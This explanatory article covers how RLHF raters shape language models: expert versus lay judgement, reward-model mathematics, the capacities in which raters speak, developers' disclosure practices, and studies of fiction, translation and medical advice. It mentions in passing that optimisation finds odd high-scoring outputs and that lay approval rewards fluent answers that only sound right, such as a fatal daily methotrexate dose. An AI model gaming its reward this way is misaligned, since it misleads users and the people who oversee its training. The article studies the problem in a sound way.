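# Expert and Lay Judgement as Targets of Learning from Human Feedback

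## How do raters shape a model, and in what capacity do they speak?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing. They can then continue almost any passage plausibly, including with falsehoods or abuse. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers show people samples of its output, ask which are better, and adjust the model so that it produces more of the better kind. These people are called raters, though research papers also call them annotators, labellers or crowdworkers.

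Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that learning from human feedback is appealing because people recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Nobody has written a formula for "a good answer" that a computer could optimise, so developers use raters' judgements instead. The choice of raters therefore matters a good deal. A lay rater has no special training in the subject of the output, while an expert has recognised training in it or a proven record. Choosing between them involves two easily confused questions: who is more likely to be right about an output, and who is entitled to decide what a model should do. A pharmacist is more likely than a passer-by to know whether a dose is safe, but that does not entitle pharmacists to decide how blunt a chatbot may be with its users.

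### A wrong dose that reads well

Suppose a user prompts a model by asking how to take the methotrexate tablets their doctor prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis. The model generates two outputs. One is a warm, well-organised set of instructions to take the 15 mg dose once a day, at the same time each day, with plenty of water, along with advice on missed doses. The other is two blunt sentences with instructions to take the 15 mg dose once a week, always on the same day and never daily, and to ask a pharmacist if the label is unclear. Methotrexate is taken weekly for arthritis, and patients who took it daily by mistake have died.

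A rater reads both outputs and picks one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Most tablets are taken daily, so even a careful lay rater with two minutes for the task has no reason to question "once a day" and some reason to prefer the friendlier answer. Lay approval is the verdict lay raters give with the time and information they have, and here it may well go to the dangerous output. A pharmacist applies an expert standard, the criteria by which competent practitioners judge work in their field, and rejects the same output immediately.

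Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report a similar real case from Anthropic's early work. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they fitted a scoring model to their raters' choices and tested it on pairs of answers written by people. One pair dealt with how US presidential elections work. The worse answer was fluent and detailed, but it gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The better answer was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The scoring model rated the fluent answer much higher. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar style may explain part of the failure, since the model's training data contained only machine-written answers. But they also had not expected their raters to check facts much, and the raters often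 chose answers with broken web links.

OpenAI had a partial safeguard when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, generally told raters to skip items that called for expertise they lacked. Their instructions for the final evaluations also listed medical advice among the "high stakes" subjects, where raters should not sacrifice truth for helpfulness, although raters had earlier been told to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. Skipping a question about methotrexate avoids adding a bad rating, but it also provides no feedback about the drug. The rule also depends on raters noticing that they lack the expertise, which is hard when an answer about an unfamiliar drug reads smoothly.

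### From labels to a trained model

Labels can cover only a sliver of what users will ask, so developers fit a second model to them. This reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$, including for outputs that no rater has ever read. The usual assumption behind the fitting is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance that a rater prefers output $A$ to output $B$ rises with the difference between their scores:

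$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. To find the scores, developers look for the reward model that makes the collected labels most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

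where $y^{+}$ is the output that the rater preferred in each pair and $y^{-}$ the one they passed over.

Ouyang and colleagues gathered labels quickly by asking each rater to rank four to nine outputs for the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They did this for about 33,000 prompts. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strongly they preferred an output, then dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. In both cases, the formula uses only which output in each pair was preferred.

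In the methotrexate example, if 70 of 100 lay raters prefer the daily-dose answer, the formula gives that answer a lead of about 0.85. If 98 of 100 pharmacists prefer the weekly-dose answer, the same formula, fitted to their labels, instead gives the weekly-dose answer a lead of about 3.9.

The last step adjusts the language model itself. Developers let it generate outputs, score them with the reward model, and strengthen whatever scored well. Left alone, this process tends to find odd outputs that score highly and please nobody, so they subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

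$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to possible outputs, $\pi_0$ for those of the starting model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) for the distance between them. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a study of models trained to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

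Even with the penalty, a modest majority among raters can become near certainty in the model. At the optimum, the probability of an output is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Stiennon and colleagues used values of $\beta$ from 0.35 down to 0.05. If the reward model faithfully reproduced a 70–30 split among lay raters, a $\beta$ of 0.35 would multiply the odds of the daily-dose answer against the weekly one by about 11, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 would multiply them by over 20 million. These figures are upper limits, because actual training stops short of the optimum. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large during optimisation.

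Some developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. The labels still shape the model, so it still matters whose they are.

### Three things a rater's verdict can be

The Bradley-Terry loss does not record who a rater was or what question they thought they were answering. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) argues that developers have mostly left this unspecified, and that a rater may speak in any of three capacities, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

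Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge a hundred thousand outputs and so hire people to judge as they would. If a rater's verdict differs from the one the designers would have given, it is a mistake, and the designers are free to overrule it. A rater working this way on the methotrexate prompt asks which answer the company's researchers would choose. If the researchers wrongly believe the drug is taken daily, a rater who matches their judgement perfectly will repeat the error.

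When a rater's verdict serves as evidence, it gives the designers a reason to change their own minds. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts, such as whether a dose is correct, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a joke offensive. The weight of a verdict about a fact depends on what the rater knows. Raters can provide evidence about a community by understanding it well, or just by belonging to a representative sample of it, as respondents to an opinion poll do.

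When raters have authority, their verdict counts because of who they are, whether or not it matches any independent truth. It gives designers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything. Coyne does not think that a lone contractor has this authority. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

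One objection is that raters usually answer a question about a value ("which output is more harmful?"), and an answer to a question looks like evidence. Coyne replies that many such questions are so open, and the cases so hard, that answering them is closer to deciding than to reporting. Another objection is that designers write the rules and pay the raters, so any authority the raters have comes from the designers. Coyne answers that governments also create agencies and then don't interfere with them. The analogy holds only where the developer doesn't interfere either, and Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly consent to this.

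Authority is the wrong capacity for raters checking a methotrexate dose, because a vote cannot change how the drug works. The same prompt also raises the question of whether a chatbot should answer dosage questions or send the user to a pharmacist, and the public may have a claim to be heard on that choice. Coyne offers criteria for deciding which capacity suits each kind of question.

### What each capacity asks of the pipeline

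The choice of capacity determines much of how a developer should run the work. Coyne traces its effect on whom to select, what to ask them, and how to check and combine their labels.

| Capacity | Selection | A question that fits | Checking | Combining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge too far | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own labels; agreement among raters | A single yes or no is usually enough |
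| Evidence about a fact | People with knowledge of the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement among raters | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people with a good sense of the community | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | The share of raters on each side |
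| Authority | A random, representative draw | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | A matter for moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

In the column on checking, a gold label is an answer that the developer treats as correct and uses to test raters. Inter-rater agreement is how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. One common measure is Cohen's kappa, $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. When raters choose between two outputs and chance agreement is 50%, agreeing 73% of the time gives a kappa of 0.46.

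Both checks measure rater competence, meaning how reliably a rater's verdicts follow the standard the rater is meant to apply. That makes sense for doses, where raters who know the subject should converge, but not for a poll. If a population splits 60–40 over a joke, two raters drawn from it at random will agree only 52% of the time, even if both report their opinions perfectly. A developer who treated this disagreement as poor work and dismissed the dissenters would lose the split that the poll was meant to measure.

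The column on combining matters because standard training already combines labels by its own rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers an output to a randomly drawn alternative. This differs from majority approval, which means that more than half of a given group would prefer one output to another in a direct contest.

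Developers might want raters to serve in several capacities at once, but Coyne finds authority and extension incompatible. Representatives of the public must be independent of the designers, and a developer removes that independence by selecting raters who agree with its staff, training them on the staff's examples and overruling them when they stray. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters who try to reflect both what the designers think and what is true will do neither accurately. Coyne makes an exception for designers who simply want whatever is medically correct, because a rater then extends their wishes best by ignoring their opinions and knowing pharmacology. This exception is broad in practice, since nearly every developer would say it wanted the correct dose. It also implies that a developer who sincerely wants correct answers should stop screening medical raters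 for agreement with its own engineers.

Of the roles raters can play, providing evidence and exercising authority are the easiest to combine. Coyne borrows an example from the political philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend towards the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random.

### How the early developers chose their raters

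Screening raters for agreement began as a way to fix a problem in OpenAI's first experiments on language models, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). When choosing among four outputs, the researchers and hired raters agreed just 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another, where chance alone would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The raters liked the resulting summaries, but the researchers thought they were poor.

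Stiennon and colleagues set out to close that gap the following year. They defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and said they hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. The raters' role was therefore to extend the researchers' judgement to more comparisons. In paid training, new raters saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement, held office hours, ran a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

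The last two figures are hard to reconcile with extension. Their margins of error overlap, so the raters probably did not match the researchers' judgements better than the researchers matched each other's. But the researchers clearly did not share a single judgement that raters could extend. When the researchers discussed comparisons first, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from haste or from points that one person had missed. Stiennon and colleagues also report that leaving out labels from raters with lower agreement did not improve the reward model.

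For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and graded the written answers. They acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They did not claim that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences.

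The effect of the screening is unclear. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test, and those raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. They also agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened group did (77% against 73%). Taste in chatbot answers may be fairly uniform among people who take this sort of work, but the comparison cannot show whether nurses or lawyers would have chosen the same way. Most of the training comparisons had a label from only one person, so there was little opportunity to detect disagreement.

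Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and picked out the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data at that point. They then judged these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, conjecturing that people who write well also judge well. They did not select for agreement with researchers, which they later measured at only about 63%, poor by the standard of the OpenAI projects. They said they hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked set of labels.

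Coyne treats this as evidence, and the hope about crowds supports him. The rule for selecting raters fits less well, because lively conversation is a weak sign that someone can tell whether an answer is true, and these same raters favoured dead links. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest scoring model trained on the workers' labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, which is a small point in the crowd's favour. Pooling many people's labels can cancel out individual slips, but not an error that most of them share, such as mistaking a weekly drug for a daily one.

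On Coyne's reading, both pipelines mix the capacities in which raters speak. OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify, which only makes sense if raters know something that the researchers do not. He faults Anthropic for a Slack channel in which, he says, staff and workers discussed hard cases, though Bai and colleagues say it was for ensuring fair pay and letting workers report problems. His more serious criticism is of OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious rater could take that as a request for the company's view, their own, or the public's. If raters interpret it differently, the reward model learns from answers to different questions, and Coyne suspects that this explains part of the low agreement among raters in the field.

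Some later projects have told raters explicitly which question to answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and instructed them to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring an output). Such labels are good evidence of opinion in the pool. Under Coyne's conditions, they would carry authority only if the pool were representative and a developer had committed to following its choices.

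### What developers disclose now

Most of what outsiders know about raters comes from those early papers. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how developers hire, select and prepare raters. Developers described this in some detail in reports from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's documents added nothing on the subject after InstructGPT. Meta described a multi-step screening for Llama 2, but not how many raters there were or where they came from, and did not discuss the topic again. The reports on Gemma and Qwen do not cover it. Anthropic says in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers, and describes the kinds of task they do.

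Secrecy between competitors is one explanation. Chalkidis gives more weight to others, including that developers have turned their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and that models now generate much of the feedback. In Anthropic's "constitutional" method, for instance, a language model judges outputs against written principles. People still choose the principles, and when the developer's own staff do so, Coyne regards the choice as a form of extension.

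Little more is public about raters in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section headed "Crowd workers", which begins on the same page as the sections on training data and usage policy. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Open models are no better documented in this respect. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, as of 2026 none comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert also reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that buyers must book labels in mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

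Coyne worries that a developer might present its raters as independent experts, or as the voice of the public, while selecting them for agreement with its staff. Responsibility for a harmful answer would then seem to lie partly with the raters, even though the developer had kept control throughout. To detect this, someone outside the company would have to compare the public description with the actual rules for hiring and dismissing raters, and for current models those rules are mostly unpublished.

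## Where do ordinary people and experts judge the same work differently?

Whether a developer hires lay raters or experts matters little if they give the same labels. OpenAI's comparison of screened and unscreened contractors could not show whether experts and lay people label differently, because all the contractors came from the same suppliers. Better evidence comes from studies in which lay people and specialists judged the same work, usually without knowing who or what had produced it.

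### Literary prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human writers with language models. The experts were 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They wrote 150 passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models of 2024, worked from the same brief, which contained twenty extracts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

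The researchers paired each human passage with a machine one. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through the research platform Prolific, judged the pairs. The writers never judged their own work. To judge quality, raters read the two passages and chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also read the author's original and chose the passage closer to it. The raters did not know which passage a machine had written.

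Chakrabarty and colleagues give their results as odds ratios. If raters choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the odds of that choice are $p/(1-p)$, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a ratio of 1 means no preference. Here the ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. Since raters had to choose one or the other, that comes to

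$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2}$$

Squaring the odds makes a preference look larger than it is. On the quality of prompted text, the experts' odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time. That is a little under three to one in favour of the human passage, rather than the eightfold preference the ratio seems to show. The lay raters' odds ratio of 1.82 corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 57% of the time.

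| Text and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | Experts: kappa | Lay raters: odds ratio | Lay raters choosing AI | Lay raters: kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

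The lower half of the table covers a second experiment. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, GPT-4o on that author's complete works. Experts now preferred the machine's prose too. The gap between the groups on quality shrank from about 31 percentage points to 12 but remained statistically significant. However, before anyone judged the fine-tuned passages, the researchers ran them through GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward constructions.

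The experts were comparing machine prose with the work of people who had the same kind of training, which might have biased them towards the human passages. But they came to prefer the machine's prose after it changed, which we would not expect if they were just favouring writers trained like them.

The kappa columns show agreement within each group, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters. The lay group's kappa is 0.08, so knowing which passage one lay rater preferred barely helps predict which one another would prefer. Either carelessness or differing tastes could produce so low a figure, and Chakrabarty and colleagues favour differing tastes. They required written reasons for every choice and excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or had an AI write their reasons. Random clicking would also have left the lay group at about 50%, but the group leaned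 towards the AI text. In a *New York Times* quiz that the researchers cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI text. The lay preference is therefore probably real, but it is slight and lay raters otherwise disagree, whereas the experts came much closer to sharing a standard.

### What the experts noticed

The experts objected partly to cliché. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram scored as more machine-like, but lay raters did not penalise them.

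To find out why, the researchers measured the density of clichés in each passage. Claude Opus 4.1 listed candidate phrases, and two of the researchers independently removed those that were not clichés. For prompted text, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

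This supports the idea that experts notice stock phrases that other readers pass over. A phrase seems stale only to someone who has met it often, and people who spend years reading fiction and marking student stories have met more stock phrases. But clichés explain only a modest part of the experts' reaction, and about three quarters of the link remains unexplained even when two other measured features of style are added.

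*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with the same 28 experts and 131 lay raters, reports the reasons raters gave for their judgements. Lay raters mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's point of view or the role of an image in the passage. One expert admired a passage for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", while a lay rater found the same passage hard to grasp and had to reread it.

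Another lay rater complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. Such sentences can make a passage less pleasant to read, but they are a poor reason to say it doesn't sound like Wallace. Some of the experts' choices may also have depended on readability. One expert, interviewed afterwards, worried about having looked mainly for it and chosen the easier passage over the more original one.

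The companion paper also shows how much the results depend on the way researchers count judgements. Chakrabarty and Dhillon took a majority vote of three experts on each pair, which magnified the preference for human writing. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of prompted pairs, compared with roughly 73% of individual judgements in the larger study. After fine-tuning, a majority of experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of pairs, and a majority of lay raters did in 69%, but the difference was not significant. With only 90 pairs, that test could easily miss a real gap, so the larger study's thousands of individual judgements are the better guide.

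### Translation

A translation can be checked against its original, so experts can be right or wrong about its quality, and researchers have compared professional translators with other raters for years. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, that machines had matched human translators of Chinese news. It also describes an earlier project covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine output higher marks than professionals did and corrected very little of it.

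In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger comparison at Google. They took ten translations of the same news texts, some of them human, from WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. Crowd workers and professional translators both scored every segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with the source text in view.

For Chinese into English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and the two human translations second and seventh, while professionals ranked the human translations first and second. For English into German, the crowd recognised good work but gave faulty work nearly the same marks. The two groups almost agreed on the best human translation, which got 5.31 from the crowd and 5.16 from the professionals, but the crowd gave the weakest machine 4.85 and the professionals gave it 3.32.

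Each segment had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd, so the crowd's scores were noisier. But noise should largely average out over more than 1,400 segments, and it would not push the scores in one direction.

The kinds of mistake partly explain the difference. Freitag and colleagues also had another group of professionals mark every error, and weighted the serious ones more heavily. In German, the machine translations received 3.3 times as many penalty points as the human ones for accuracy, but only 2.1 times as many for fluency. A mistranslated phrase can be good German, and a rater who reads quickly for sense will miss the error.

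The crowd also marked down a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, below two machine translations, while professionals ranked it third, below only the other human translations. Freitag and colleagues think this supports the view that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easy to check.

Machine translation and the design of the comparisons have both improved a great deal since then. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 600 English–Russian translations. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in each translation. A lay group of native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation did the same under the same rules. The researchers then checked how many of the severe errors marked by one expert were also found by other people.

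Another expert found 65% of them. Lay raters found 56% when they saw two translations of the same text together, and 50% when they saw one at a time. A second expert agreed with the first about which of two translations was better 75% of the time, and lay raters did so 68% or 65% of the time, depending on the layout.

About 47% of the passages that lay raters marked as errors matched an expert's mark, slightly more than the 44% for a second expert, but the lay raters missed more errors. Time may be part of the reason, since experts spent about 21 minutes on each translation and lay raters about 10. With bilingual raters and careful instructions, the gap between lay people and experts was smaller than the gap between two experts' actual agreement and full agreement.

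Popov and colleagues also tested language models as judges. A system that merged reports from three models found 82% of the severe errors, and its ranking of translations matched the experts' ranking slightly better than the lay raters' ranking did. Judging 10,000 translations would cost about $49,000 with experts, $6,500 with lay raters and $1,720 with the AI system.

Experts still set the standard for the AI judges, which worked from sample annotations that several linguists had agreed on. When the researchers instead gave one model samples from the competition's ordinary annotations, it did worse at finding errors than with no samples.

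Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that findings like these should concern anyone who trains a reward model, because reward models and automatic measures of translation quality do much the same job. He adds that existing metrics and reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best annotations can improve them further. If so, lay labels on translation errors may now add little.

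A literary translation has to be good prose as well as accurate. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024), both students and professional translators preferred human translations, the students about 82% of the time and the professionals about 94%. The students picked the best and worst from a set while the professionals scored each translation separately, so the method may account for some of the difference.

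Ordinary readers also preferred human translations in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), where 15 avid readers compared published translations of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels with new ones by an AI system. They chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages (68%), often because they found it clearer and more immersive. But they could not reliably tell which version was human, guessing right in only 17 of 30 cases. They also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, so that belief may have influenced some of their verdicts.

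These readers had no expert training, but they leaned towards human prose, while Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay raters leaned towards machine prose. Passage length doesn't explain the difference, since the translated passages averaged roughly 300 words. More plausible reasons are that avid readers have more practice than the typical online participant, and that the human text came from a published book rather than an imitation written for $75. Lay people vary widely, so a result from one lay group may not apply to another.

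### Health advice

Patients cannot usually check medical advice against an original. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public's questions. Four practising physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and the rest as low-accuracy.

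The researchers then ran three experiments, each with about 100 lay people. Every participant read ten questions, with answers drawn at random from 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for both doctors' answers and low-accuracy AI answers, and 53% of the time for high-accuracy AI answers, which is close to chance. Yet they rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. They also reported understanding the AI answers slightly better than the doctors' answers.

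When participants did not know the source of the answers, they rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'. Participants also said they were inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice, some of which was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary care.

In one exchange on the site, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube between the ribs. The model answered that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. A specialist would see this as evading a question with a fairly clear answer, while a patient could see it as professional caution.

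The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Answers classed as "low-accuracy" were not always wrong, since the class included answers that received one "yes" and three "maybes" from physicians and no rejections. Lay ratings also varied with accuracy, as the better AI answers were rated higher than the doctors' answers and the worse ones only the same.

Lay readers who preferred an AI answer to a doctor's were not necessarily wrong. Physicians graded only the AI answers for accuracy, and HealthTap's doctors wrote hurriedly; one reply, about taping an athlete's fingers, was full of misspellings. Presentation could explain the lay judgements, although the three sets of answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score. Readability scores are based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, so they would not reflect a muddled explanation or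 a careless tone.

Experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source, and lay participants trusted good AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor. A fair comparison of the two groups therefore has to hide the source from both.

The 44% rate of poor answers comes from an older model, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But even if only one answer in a thousand were bad, a patient would find an error like the wrong methotrexate dose just as hard to recognise.

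### When the groups agree

In all three fields, lay groups rated machine output more favourably than experts did, at least when both judged the same work. The gap varied a good deal in size, and much of that variation came from how easy the flaws were to see.

In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), professional translators strongly preferred human translations to Google Translate's. A second group, made up of creative writers and copy editors who never saw the original, did too. They were not lay readers, but like lay readers, they could not check the translations for accuracy. The machine translations were so stilted and poorly connected that readers could see these faults without the source.

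Freitag and colleagues argue that inexperienced raters can give a useful signal while machine translation is poor, but that the signal risks disappearing as quality improves. As models stop making obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones only specialists catch. If so, lay and expert judgements should differ more as models get better.

In the fiction experiments, by contrast, expert and lay judgements moved closer together as the machine's prose improved, because fine-tuning had removed the faults that the experts disliked and the lay raters had never minded. Progress can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on which faults it removes first.

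The same piece of work may contain some faults that anyone can see and others that only an expert can find. Anyone can tell when a booking website fails to load, but its users cannot see that the code lets a stranger read other customers' records, and even a programmer may have to read the code or try to break in to find this out. Two versions of the site could therefore look and work the same to every lay rater even though one is unfit for release.

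People who cannot assess the content of a piece of writing judge it by its presentation. This is often sensible, because it is hard for a person to write clearly about a subject like lung surgery without understanding something about it. But language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so fluency has become a much weaker sign of accuracy. Developers who train models on lay approval may weaken it further by rewarding answers for sounding right.

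Groups of lay raters can match professional fact-checkers on some news stories when they have relevant knowledge of their own, so lay raters aren't generally unreliable on facts. Experts also don't always agree with each other. Psychiatrists, for example, can disagree sharply about the same chatbot reply.

It also matters whether the expert's verdict concerns truth or taste. A lay rater who misses a mistranslation that a linguist finds has made a mistake, and would probably admit it once shown the original. The same is true of a patient who approved of a dangerous dose. But someone who prefers smooth, familiar prose to a difficult passage has not misread anything, and learning that MFA graduates disagree gives them no clear reason to enjoy the smooth prose less. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their lay raters resemble the book-buying public more closely than the experts do.

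Even in fiction, expert judgement rests partly on knowledge. Whether a passage sounds like Wallace has something close to a correct answer, and on prompted text the experts agreed more about style than about quality (a kappa of 0.58 against 0.41). Whether a phrase is a cliché depends on how often other writers have used it, but whether clichés spoil a story is less clearly a matter of fact. An expert who rejects a passage may be relying on all of these judgements, but a preference label records only that the expert preferred the other passage.

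## What does a model learn when its raters disagree?

Developers usually pool everyone's labels and fit one reward model to them. If a pharmacist and a lay rater pick different answers, the reward model still has to give each answer a single score. This is justified if raters who disagree are estimating the same true score with some error, which is the usual assumption, but not if they hold different standards. In that case, fitting the scores amounts to counting votes, and the counting rule determines whose standard the model learns.

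### The voting rule inside the fit

In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed scoring each candidate in an election by how well it does, on average, against the others. For model outputs, the Borda score is

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

where $z$ is an output drawn at random from those that developers compare, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$.

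In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved for human feedback that Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by this score, given unlimited labels and a reward model that can score every output independently. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results and give a short proof.

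The proof starts from the loss that developers minimise. At the minimum, a small change to any output's score $r(y)$ must leave the loss unchanged. Differentiating the loss with respect to $r(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is the average win rate the reward model predicts for $y$, and the right side is $y$'s actual average win rate. If we define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$, then $\mathrm{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$ for every output $y$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, $f$ is too, so an output with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

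The fit only has to get each output's average right. It can be wrong about any particular contest, as long as the errors cancel.

### A wrong answer that wins every majority

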